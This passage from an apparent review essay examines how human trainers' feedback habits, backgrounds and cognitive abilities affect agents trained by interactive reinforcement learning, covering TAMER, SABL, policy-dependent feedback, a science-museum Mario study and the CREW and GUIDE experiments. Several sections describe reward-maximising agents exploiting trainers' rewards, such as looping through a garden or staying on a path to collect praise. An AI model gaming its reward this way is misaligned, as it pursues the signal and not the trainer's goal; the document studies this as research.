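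Looking ahead also brought a benefit that TAMER lacks. Among robots that had completed all five trips, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 could reach the water from each of ten cells off the best route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, nine of those 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. The robots with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned something about the goal as well as which way to turn, although some may also have visited more of the maze during training.

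### Praise for familiar places

Larger tasks have too many situations for an agent to recalculate them all at every move. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that concentrated its calculations on cells within reach of the robot's current position, using the same continuing task and keeping γ at 0.99. The median number of moves before the first arrival rose from 70 to 250, and significantly fewer robots completed ten trips within the 450 moves allowed (p = 0.0001).

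Knox and Stone's explanation resembles the loop between policy and trainer in Tetris. All predicted values start at zero, and most feedback is positive, so places the robot has visited soon have higher values than places it hasn't. The robot stays near the places it has visited and never takes the steps close to the water. Its trainer therefore can't praise those steps, and without that praise the robot has little reason to go there. Maps of the predicted values from four training sessions fit this account, since cells far from the robot's path often still had a value of zero.

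Robots in this version also had trouble sustaining good behaviour. Some completed a trip by the shortest route and then got worse. This happened to four of 11 in the continuing task and seven of nine in the episodic one, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers praise more after a perfect trip, which makes finishing the next trip less attractive in an episodic task.

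Trainers can't solve the problem by punishing everything. Constant punishment works in an episodic maze whose only exit is the goal, because the robot learns to end the episode quickly. But Knox and Stone added a pit that is closer to the start than the goal is, and a constantly punished robot will go to the pit instead. In this maze too, agents that recalculated every cell did far better when the task continued after each arrival (p < 0.0001).

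None of this directly explains the failed Tetris agents, because they ignored future reward. For them, reward positivity matters mainly if trainers praise a bad placement or fail to punish it.

### When the trainer and the robot perceive different things

Feedback can also fail when the trainer judges well, responds on time and punishes where necessary. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled social robot at the MIT Media Lab. The only trainer was Knox, the paper's first author and TAMER's co-inventor, so a lack of expertise can't explain the failed sessions.

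Knox held a remote control with one button for positive reward and one for negative, and moved an object around the room. Motion-capture cameras tracked the object, and Nexi used the object's distance and direction to choose whether to turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. By changing only the feedback and the object's movements, Knox taught Nexi five behaviours, including going up to the object, stopping at a conversational distance from it and turning away.

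Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the software's information about what was happening didn't match what Knox saw. The most common cause was that the object moved out of the cameras' range, and the software kept using the object's last known position while Knox could see the real one. If the software still placed the object on the robot's left after Knox had carried it to the right, Knox would see a left turn as wrong and punish it. The agent would then learn not to turn left when the object was on its left. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

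The other mismatch was in timing. Nexi needed a moment to accelerate after changing actions, so the software recorded a turn as starting before anyone could see it. A trainer who responded promptly could therefore reward the wrong action. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, which gave trainers enough time to see the action and respond. When several actions had equal predictions, Nexi repeated its previous action, so there were fewer ambiguous changes early in training.

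They also guarded against mistaken punishment. Nexi predicted reward from the most similar past examples of the same action, and the software shrank each example's reward towards zero the less its situation resembled the current one. A few early punishments were therefore less likely to make the robot avoid an action in every situation.

Knox taught the first behaviour, going to the object, before the alarm existed, and it took 27.3 minutes of active training. Knox taught the other four after the alarm was introduced, and they took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each. But by then Knox had half a day more practice and was using what seemed to be a better teaching strategy, and some of the later behaviours may have been easier to teach.

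## Which feedback habits differ between people, and do they predict success?

Lay trainers seldom know how an agent will use their feedback, so they respond in whatever way feels natural. Researchers have good evidence that people's feedback habits differ, but much less evidence that any one habit produces better agents, partly because a habit that works with one learning algorithm can fail with another.

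### How often people respond

Feedback frequency is the easiest habit to measure, but more feedback did not yield better agents in the Tetris experiment. The measure also combines responses to good and bad actions, so it can change as the agent improves even if the trainer's habits stay the same. For example, a trainer might respond to 90 percent of correct actions and 10 percent of incorrect ones. This trainer responds to 30 percent of all actions when the agent gets a quarter of them right, and 82 percent when it gets 90 percent right. If the trainer's two response rates were reversed, the overall rate would fall from 70 percent to 18 percent.

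The agent has changed, but both trainers have kept the same habits. If trainers of good agents give feedback more often, the extra feedback may have helped, or trainers who like to praise may have had more good behavior to respond to.

Trainers also tend to give feedback less often as training goes on. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this may be because trainers get tired or because they see less need to comment as the agent improves.

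### What people mean by silence

Many dog trainers reward good behaviour with treats and ignore bad behaviour, so withholding a treat signals disapproval. When a trainer only scolds, silence signals approval instead. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) classifies trainers by this difference, and *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) extends the analysis to more people.

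The participants taught a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Only one direction was correct for each rat, so the researchers could count responses to correct and incorrect actions separately. They classed a trainer as usually responding to correct actions if the trainer gave explicit feedback on more than half of them, and they applied the same rule to incorrect actions.

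| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

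The volunteers' figures count training sessions, although the 2014 paper labels them as participants. The sessions came from 105 people who each taught one or more dogs. The researchers recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training communities, which probably raised the reward-focused share. The Mechanical Turk figures combine three studies with differently drawn agents and include only sessions in which the agent got at least half of the situations right. If one strategy often led to complete failure, those failures would be missing from the table.

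In the first volunteer study, people used the same strategy in both halves of 85 percent of sessions. Ten of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused became balanced, and Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that this switch often went with better performance by the agent. They suggest that people began punishing the remaining mistakes once the agent was mostly right. If so, the agent's improvement may have caused the switch rather than resulted from it.

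About 8.5 percent of the volunteers' explicit responses had the wrong sign, compared with 3.4 percent in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. Some participants said they had mixed up the keys or responded at the wrong moment.

### An algorithm that learns what silence means

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The chance of silence is μ₊ after an action that the trainer considers correct and μ₋ after one that the trainer considers incorrect. The third number, ε, is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action. Then

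P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the dog has four possible actions and no idea which is correct, so the one it tries has a 25 percent chance of being right. The trainer says nothing, and ε is 0.05. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives very different answers for different trainers:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance that the action was correct, after silence |
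|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), applies this rule after every action and then takes the action most likely to be correct. SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, infers it during training. Once explicit feedback has established the correct action for some rats, I-SABL can use the trainer's silences on those rats to infer what silence means for the others.

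In the first volunteer study, the researchers set SABL to expect a balanced trainer and compared it with two algorithms that treat feedback as a number. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, compared with 17 and 19 percent with the other two. SABL's lead can't come from interpreting silence, because silence carries no information under a balanced strategy and SABL ignored it. SABL used only the last keypress after each action, so people could correct a slip, which may have helped.

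The second study directly tested how to interpret a trainer's silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. Most of these volunteers had experience with dogs, and 62 of the 83 sessions began as reward-focused.

SABL's success rate fell from 53 percent in the first study to 23 percent in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of reward-focused trainers, whose silences SABL ignored. If they are right, a reward-focused habit predicts failure with algorithms that ignore silence, such as TAMER. But the two groups of volunteers may have differed in other ways, and the published results don't compare individual trainers' success by strategy.

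In tests with simulated trainers, misinterpreting the trainer's silence slowed an agent's learning or made it fail. In a 15-by-15 grid with 192 candidate policies, the trainer rewarded correct moves and usually gave no feedback on mistakes. An agent given this strategy in advance identified the right policy after 65 steps on average, and I-SABL took 69. An agent that ignored silence took 153 steps, and one that treated silence as approval failed in most runs.

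These tests also show why the number of keypresses is a poor measure of teaching. I-SABL learned the task from a punishment-focused trainer with only about 15 explicit signals, compared with 39 from a balanced trainer, though it took 76 steps instead of 44.

Real people can be harder to interpret than simulated ones. One volunteer rewarded every correct move at first, later rewarded correct moves only at random, and ignored mistakes throughout. Early in the session, silence meant that the dog was wrong, but later it meant very little. I-SABL cannot represent such a change because it fits one strategy to the whole session.

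### Standards that move with the agent

A trainer's feedback on an action may also depend on how well the agent has recently behaved, which is called *policy-dependent feedback*. MacGlashan and colleagues tested for this on Mechanical Turk with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

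Each participant trained one dog for three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog behaved badly, passably or well on the first two walks, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk every dog took the detour, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same first step.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
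| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01). Those two did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers' feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

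A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is the expected future reward if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route.

For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, yet participants gave this dog clearly negative ratings. The formula therefore explains the effect of a bad history but doesn't fully explain how participants rated the dog. They may have compared the dog with the task's standard as well as with its own past, or punished it for failing to improve.

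The ratings also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between 20.7 and 24.6. But each participant saw only one history, so the experiment can't show whether some people shift their standards more than others.

Shifting standards can make a TAMER agent unlearn good behavior, because TAMER treats every signal as a lasting label on an action. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 3 for the best route and 2 for a detour that once earned praise. If the trainer comes to take the best route for granted and gives it only one keypress each time, the predicted reward for that route falls towards 1. Once it drops below 2, the agent goes back to the detour. This doesn't happen if the trainer stops responding altogether, because TAMER then skips the update. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of such unlearning from their own work with a robot.

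Evidence on whether steadier trainers do better is thin. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a 2011 study by Pilarski and colleagues in which an agent used human feedback directly as reward and learned useful behaviour when the feedback was consistent, but worse behaviour when it was not. They also describe tests with synthetic feedback in which algorithms succeeded or failed depending on whether the feedback was the kind they were designed for. A trainer's shifting standard should therefore hurt learning with some algorithms and be harmless, or even useful, with others.

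### Reward as a message

Trainers sometimes give reward in anticipation of a good action, according to work by Thomaz and Breazeal that Loftin and colleagues cite. A TAMER agent playing Tetris would credit that reward to the previous placement. But the finding is about trainers in general and doesn't show that those who did this most ended up with worse agents.

Even feedback about past actions can have two purposes. A trainer might give reward as an incentive, expecting the learner to seek as much of it as possible, or as a message that the action was correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which purpose people have in mind in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In their task, a dog had to get from the bottom left of a nine-tile grid to a house at the top right. The correct path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other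 four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid.

If a trainer gives a dog +1 for each correct step and −1 for each incorrect one, going straight home takes four steps and earns 4. The dog could instead walk up twice and right once, cut down through the garden and step back out to the start. This lap earns four rewards and two punishments, a total of 2, so one lap followed by the walk home earns 6. A dog that understands the signals as messages goes home, while one that maximises reward can keep repeating the lap to earn more, which is the positive circuits problem.

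In the first experiment, 39 people rated every possible step, each taken by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock to some treats. The lap through the garden earned an average total of +1.20. Ho and colleagues also asked them which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile. According to those answers, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat.

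Most people in this group taught in one of two ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking backwards, and punished it for entering the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller clusters. Misunderstanding the task explains little of the difference, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned going to the house when asked what the dog should learn.

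This difference could matter even for an agent that considers only immediate reward. Such an agent would learn to walk to the house if the first group trained it, but if the second group did, it might learn that a step back is as good as a step forward and never get there. The experiment didn't test this, because each dog took only one step.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether people dropped the extra rewards as a dog improved. They programmed the dog to improve over several days whatever its trainer did. In the longer version, rewards for correct steps along the path declined, but they still averaged about 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1 after seven days of perfect behavior. In the shorter version, all 37 people rated their training above the midpoint of the rating scale, although their feedback had no effect on the dog.

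### When the learner takes reward literally

In three further experiments, with 180 people in each, the dog or child on the screen actually learned from the feedback. Some learners treated the feedback as evidence about which action was correct, and others tried to maximise their total reward. People taught both kinds to stay on the path but were much more successful at getting the first kind to the house. The reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path, collecting praise.

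People did not respond by cutting the rewards that these learners exploited. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that could plan ahead, even though those learners were better at exploiting them. In simulations, however, a teacher could teach every type of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden. A trainer who teaches this way should therefore succeed with a wider range of algorithms, though Ho and colleagues did not test this by comparing individual trainers.

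Using reward as a message does not explain why some people fail with TAMER, because TAMER ignores future reward. Ho notes in *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* that a learner that treats reward as a message and one that maximises reward can diverge only if the second gives weight to future feedback.

### What trainers assume about the learner

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied trainers' assumptions by giving people different learners to teach. They reasoned that the easiest learner to teach must be the closest to what people expect. They recruited 791 people on Mechanical Turk, and each was asked to teach three dogs, one after another.

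Each dog stood in a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and the trainer had 40 steps to teach it to walk right from every tile. The dog started on the tile next to the door and returned to that tile whenever it went through. To teach it what to do on the other tiles, the trainer first had to get it to move left, by rewarding moves away from the door or punishing moves towards it, and then teach it to walk right instead. An ideal teacher who knew exactly how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average, whichever type of learner the dog was.

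| Learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Ignores future reward, latest feedback counts most | 47–51% |
| Discount factor 0.1, latest feedback counts most | 47% |
| Discount factor 0.45, latest feedback counts most | 35–37% |
| Discount factor 0.9, latest feedback counts most | 22–25% |
| Adds up all feedback on each action | 30–33% |
| Averages all feedback on each action | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the display. Among the first four learners, people did worse as future reward mattered more, which fits the idea that people label actions one at a time. The last two learners complicate that idea because they also treat feedback as a comment on the action and ignore the future, yet people taught them much less successfully than the learner in the first row.

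They differ in how quickly they revise a lesson. Suppose a trainer has rewarded a step to the left three times with +1 and now wants to discourage it. The learner in the first row gives the latest signal a weight of 0.9, so a single −1 moves its estimate from 0.999 to about −0.80. A learner that adds up or averages all feedback needs four −1 signals before its estimate becomes negative. People seem to expect a learner to act on their latest signal, even if it contradicts earlier ones.

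The order of the feedback was essential in this task. Chuang and colleagues took each person's responses to a given step from a given tile, shuffled their order, and fed them to 1,000 simulated learners per person. None of them learned the task. A trainer who always responded the same way to the same action would therefore have failed at this task.

At most about half of the dogs learned the task, even with the easiest type of learner. Each person taught three dogs of the same type, so the data could be used to check whether the same people kept succeeding, but Chuang and colleagues reported success rates only by type of learner and display.

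## Do technical background, age or experience make someone a better trainer?

Four of the 19 people who taught Mountain Car agents in 2009 had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone report that these four did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better, but the groups are too small to rule out a large advantage for either one. If scores vary equally in both groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/15), or about 0.56 standard deviations. Even if the averages had been identical, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 1.2 standard deviations in either direction, which is roughly the gap between an average trainer and the average of the best five.

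For Tetris, Knox and Stone plotted separate curves for trainers with an AI background and trainers with no technical background. They didn't give the averages as numbers, state the size of each group or test the difference. At least a quarter of the nine Tetris trainers couldn't program, so the non-technical group may have had only three members. One lucky game can greatly change the average of a group that small. The 809-line game would add about 270 lines to the average of three people, or 135 to the average of six.

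The two groups of Tetris trainers also received different instructions, according to the sheets in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). AI students and postdocs got theirs by email, with an offer of vodka or a good meal for whoever trained the best agent. For people from outside computer science, an experimenter read the instructions aloud and could answer questions, and their sheet didn't mention the prize. The prize may have made the AI researchers try harder, and the personal help may have made up for some of the others' inexperience. Comparing the two groups' curves would therefore reveal little about the effect of technical background.

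### Scoring a robot's mistakes

Familiarity with machine learning also made no clear difference in a more recent experiment with a robot that wasn't learning at the time. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to watch a robot play the card game Set and score every attempt from 1 to 10. The player looks for three cards among twelve that are either all the same or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). The robot made planned mistakes before finding each solution.

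People gave partial credit in different ways. Nine gave higher scores when the robot's choice included cards from the solution, seven when more of the four features fitted the rule, and 20 for both reasons. A simple formula based on these two quantities explained, on average, 84 percent of the variation in each person's scores.

The researchers used each person's formula as an automatic scorer to train a model in simulation. Some ways of scoring produced significantly better models than others, but familiarity with machine learning, AI or Set had no significant effect. Only 12 of the 36 people knew machine learning well or fairly well, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The formulas also left out people's slips and lapses of attention, so if technical people score more consistently, this method would hide much of their advantage.

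### Families training Mario at a science museum

The NEMO science museum in Amsterdam hosted a far larger study of TAMER. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reported the first results from 561 visitors, 209 adults and 352 children. A fuller account, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), reported that they were aged 6 to 72, and that 221 were female and 340 male. Up to four people, usually relatives or friends, trained their own agents in the same room, facing away from each other's screens. They had 15 minutes and no practice.

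The agents played Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Mario runs and jumps to the right through a level full of pits and monsters. Finishing a level earns 100 points, and collecting a coin or killing a monster earns 1. Dying subtracts 10 points, and every time step subtracts 0.01. Each agent chose among 12 combinations of direction, jumping and sprinting, and learned only from keypresses.

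Everyone saw a bar chart of their own agent's scores. Some people also saw a leaderboard with the names, latest scores and ranks of everyone training in their group. The researchers told some people to smile or frown along with their keypresses because the agent would learn from their faces too, although it didn't. They assigned people at random to four conditions:

| Condition | Leaderboard | Told to use facial expressions | Trainers analysed |
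|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 109 |
| Facial expression | No | Yes | 100 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 135 |
| Competitive facial expression | Yes | Yes | 154 |

The table covers 498 people because the researchers excluded 63 others. Five children lacked parental consent, three people had never played Super Mario Bros and couldn't judge Mario's behaviour, one had a connection problem and one left after five minutes. The other 53 misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and alternated rapidly between the two keys, or interrupted their relatives. The researchers did not report these people's ages. If many were young children, the results make children look like better trainers than they are.

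### Did competition help?

The researchers expected the leaderboard to improve the agents and the instruction about facial expressions to make them worse by distracting trainers. They tested each frozen final policy over 20 games. The differences went in the expected directions but were tiny. In the table below, *r* measures effect size, where 0 means no difference and 0.1 is conventionally small.

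| Comparison | Feedback given | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard against none, keys only | More (r = 0.10, p = 0.05) | Higher (r = 0.04, p = 0.30) |
| Leaderboard against none, with facial expressions | More (r = 0.06, p = 0.15) | Higher (r = 0.05, p = 0.21) |
| Facial expressions against keys only, no leaderboard | Similar | Lower (r = 0.06, p = 0.21) |
| Facial expressions against keys only, with leaderboard | Similar | Lower (r = 0.04, p = 0.28) |

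If we pick one trainer at random from the competitive condition and one from the control condition, an *r* of 0.10 means the competitive trainer gives more feedback about 56 percent of the time. An *r* of 0.04 means the competitive trainer's agent scores higher about 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The effect sizes fit the p-values best if the tests were one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values.

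A later analysis of the same experiment seems more positive. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that competition significantly improved the agents (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most (p = 0.01). But according to the 2020 paper, the researchers had added the highest level that an agent usually reached in the final test as a variable in the analysis.

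That variable is a result of training. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the best trainers from each group, because the leaderboard may have changed who ended up among the best. Members of the same family also trained together and, in the competitive conditions, saw each other's scores, so their results may not be independent. The simple comparisons in the table are safer to rely on, and they show at most a slight benefit.

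The final scores formed three clusters in every condition. These clusters are weaker evidence about trainers than the two peaks in the Tetris scores, because each finished level adds 100 points, which creates the gaps between clusters.

### Children and adults, girls and boys

Li, Hung and Whiteson report that agents learned to play from both adults' and children's feedback. They also say the effects of the leaderboard and the facial-expression instruction differed by age and gender, but give no numbers. None of the three papers reports average scores for children and adults, or for male and female trainers. The study therefore shows that children can train a TAMER agent, but not whether they do it as well as adults.

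The only published figures on age and gender concern the instruction to use facial expressions. In Li and colleagues' 2016 analysis, which gave no effect sizes, this instruction significantly harmed agents trained by female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008) and those whose agents performed poorly (p = 0.01). The researchers had wanted to know whether a second way of giving feedback would place a different mental load on people of different ages and genders, and a young child may well find it hard to make faces while judging Mario. But the result doesn't show whether girls train worse than boys without that instruction.

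The finding also needs to be replicated, because dividing people by gender, age and success gives researchers many chances to find a striking difference. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons they made. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.008 or lower would be about 9 percent.

The instruction made people move their faces more, especially around the mouth, but they pressed the keys about as often. Software that guessed from a trainer's face whether a keypress was positive or negative was right 66 percent of the time in the control condition and 78 percent in the competitive facial-expression condition. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

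### Knowing the game and knowing the agent

Experience with video games might help people judge Mario's moves, but the museum study can't show whether it does. Li and colleagues list gaming experience among the factors they didn't control, and they excluded the three people who had never played Super Mario Bros.

Experience might even lower the scores. Trainers began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which is easy to teach and helps him finish the level, the main source of points. They later moved on to harder behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Keen players had a good reason to teach this, because a mushroom makes Mario stronger in the original game. But Mario had to unlearn running to the right, and average scores dropped in the middle of training. A trainer could therefore teach exactly what they wanted and still get a low score.

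Before the museum study, the first author trained ten agents on the first level, and they averaged 120 points after 12 attempts. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm needed about 500 attempts to reach a similar score. The visitors' agents averaged below 60 points in every condition, even though they could also earn points on two further levels. The first author knew how the agent worked, wasn't limited to a single session without practice, and may have kept more strictly to behaviour that earns points.

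The six expert roboticists who tried to teach a Nao robot to clear toys off a table also did far worse than the researchers who knew the robot's algorithm. Knowing the particular agent may therefore matter more than a general technical background, although people who build an agent usually have far more practice with it.

### Experience with robots

Experience with robots seems to help people who teach by demonstration. In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019), robots taught by more experienced people received better performance ratings (p = 0.0389). The most experienced group had previously taught robots by moving the robots' arms by hand, and the middle group had general robotics experience. Only the difference between the most and least experienced groups was significant.

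The researchers suggest that general knowledge of robots may matter more than practice guiding them, because the two most experienced groups performed similarly. This argument is weak because the middle group didn't differ significantly from the least experienced group either.

A person who demonstrates a task has to perform it, so better control of the robot directly improves what it learns from. A person who gives live reward only has to judge the robot's behaviour, so findings about demonstrators may not apply. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier findings that call for the same caution, including a correlation between gaming experience and remote control of a drone, which involves steering rather than judging.

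In one study, people used a keyboard to demonstrate tasks to a robot. Roboticists and non-roboticists interacted with the robot differently, which affected how well some of the algorithms performed. Taylor and colleagues recommend recruiting people with varied backgrounds, including different ages, genders and levels of experience with games and AI.

Several recent studies have recorded people's experience, but their samples rarely allow a useful comparison. *BlenDAgger* (2026), which had people correct a robot's movements, recruited 15 participants and removed the only one with the highest rating on both measures of robotics experience. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recruited ten people, all with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) included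 eight people with no experience of machine learning, eight with some and ten with a lot, which is a better spread, but they taught by demonstration rather than reward.

Studies also use the word "expert" for very different people. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) used it for the 40 percent of participants, all of them students, who said they were familiar with robot programming. Someone could be familiar with robot programming without knowing anything about how a robot learns from reward.

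*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used a design that would suit a larger comparison. Eight people rated an agent's behaviour, and the researchers ran the learning algorithm five times on the reward model learned from each person's ratings. Averaging the five runs reduces the effect of luck in the agent's learning, so differences between the raters' results depend more on their ratings. Eight people are too few to compare by expertise, and none of them had to respond while an agent kept moving.

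### Do dog trainers bring their habits with them?

Dog trainers have found that rewarding good behaviour causes fewer unwanted side effects than punishing bad behaviour. Loftin and colleagues suggest that people often apply this approach to virtual agents without realising it. That might explain why reward-focused teaching was much more common among their volunteers, some of whom came from dog-training communities, than on Mechanical Turk. However, the Mechanical Turk participants were also paid, so dog training may explain only part of the difference, or none of it. If reward-focused teaching does come from dog training, dog trainers may do worse with TAMER, which ignores silence, than with I-SABL.

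## Do cognitive tests predict who will train a good agent?

Background, age and experience are rough guides to what a trainer can do. Researchers at Duke University measured ability more directly by giving 50 adults six short cognitive tests before having them train agents in three games. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) used the results to demonstrate a software platform of the same name for experiments with people and AI agents. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same tests and games to evaluate a new learning algorithm. Both papers report that people who scored higher on the tests trained better agents.

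Unlike feedback frequency, a score from a test taken beforehand can't change because the agent has improved.

### The six tests

| Test | What the person does | What the software measures |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball on the left of the screen with a target on the right, within five seconds | Distance from the correct position |
| Reflex | Clicks as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green | Reaction time |
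| Theory of behaviour | Watches a ball move in a fixed pattern for five seconds, then marks where it will be one second after it starts moving again | Distance from the correct position |
| Mental rotation | Finds the one piece out of three that cannot be rotated to match a target piece | Share of correct answers |
| Mental fitting | Finds the one piece out of three that fits together with a target piece | Share of correct answers |
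| Spatial mapping | Watches a video of an agent moving through a maze with a restricted view, then picks out the maze from three | Share of correct answers |

The researchers reversed the sign of the distances and reaction times so that a higher score always means better performance. Each test had only six trials, and according to the instruction video, all the tests together would take about seven minutes.

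Tests this short give only a rough measure of a person's ability. Someone who guesses every answer on the mental rotation test has a 10 percent chance of getting at least four of the six right. Someone who would get 70 percent right on a very long test will typically score about 19 percentage points above or below that on six questions.

### Clicking and hovering

In the bowling game, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before it curves, and which way it curves. A game has ten rolls, and the agent scores a point for each pin it knocks down. In the treasure hunt, the agent explores a maze and sees only the areas near the places it has visited. In hide-and-seek, it chases a hider that runs away. An attempt at either maze game lasts at most 15 seconds, and the agent's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

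In CREW, trainers clicked a positive or a negative button. The agents learned only from these clicks, using a version of Deep TAMER that could choose from a continuous range of actions. The software credited each click to actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier in bowling and 0.2 to 1 second earlier in the two maze games.

In GUIDE, trainers kept the mouse over a scale running from negative to positive, and the software recorded a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The researchers assumed that every trainer's judgement lagged behind the action by the same amount, two seconds in bowling and one second in the maze games. They chose these delays after trying the games themselves. The software added the trainer's value to the task's own reward, and the agent maximised the total with a discount factor of 0.99. A GUIDE agent could therefore learn something from the task even if its trainer's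 feedback was useless, which a TAMER agent cannot do.

The researchers tested saved versions of each agent under conditions it had not met in training. They used 100 attempts in each maze game but only one game of bowling. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between about 45% and 55% over 100 attempts. A single game of bowling is a much less reliable measure of an agent's skill, so any link between trainers' cognitive test scores and their agents' bowling would be harder to detect.

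### One group of trainers or two?

The same 50 people very probably took part in both studies, though neither paper states this outright. The studies had the same sample size, tests, games and payment of $20. To illustrate the two kinds of feedback in GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues show clicks and hover values that one person gave on the same task. They also compare GUIDE with Deep TAMER across "our 50 human trainers". Each session lasted an hour and a half, long enough for seven minutes of tests and two rounds of training of about half an hour each.

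If so, the two papers share one set of test scores from one sample of people. Where the correlations in GUIDE resemble those in CREW, they suggest that the pattern holds for two kinds of feedback, but they don't show that it would appear in another group of trainers.

If the same people trained agents by both methods, researchers could check whether those who did well by clicking also did well by hovering. A strong correlation would be direct evidence of lasting differences between trainers, which the Tetris experiments could not provide. Neither paper reports this correlation.

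### Which test went with which game

These are the significant positive correlations that Zhang and colleagues name in CREW:

| Agent's score in | Tests with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Bowling | None |
| Treasure hunt | Theory of behaviour, mental rotation, mental fitting |
| Hide-and-seek | Reflex |
| All three games combined | Mental rotation, mental fitting, overall test score |

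GUIDE found similar results. Scores on the mental rotation and mental fitting tests were the strongest predictors of overall success, and people with faster reactions trained better hide-and-seek agents.

A plausible explanation for the reaction-time result is that hide-and-seek changes quickly, so a trainer who responds sooner is more likely to have the feedback credited to the right action. CREW did not credit a click to any action taken more than a second earlier. Late keypresses cause the same problem in Mountain Car.

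Two details make this explanation less certain. The treasure hunt had the same one-second limit, but reaction time was not among its significant predictors. The moving hider may explain the difference, since an agent chasing it has to change direction more often. The explanation also fits GUIDE less well, because GUIDE shifted everyone's feedback by exactly one second. A trainer who responded after half a second would also have had their feedback applied to the wrong action, an earlier one. Under that rule, the best trainer is one whose delay stays close to one second, and responding faster doesn't help.

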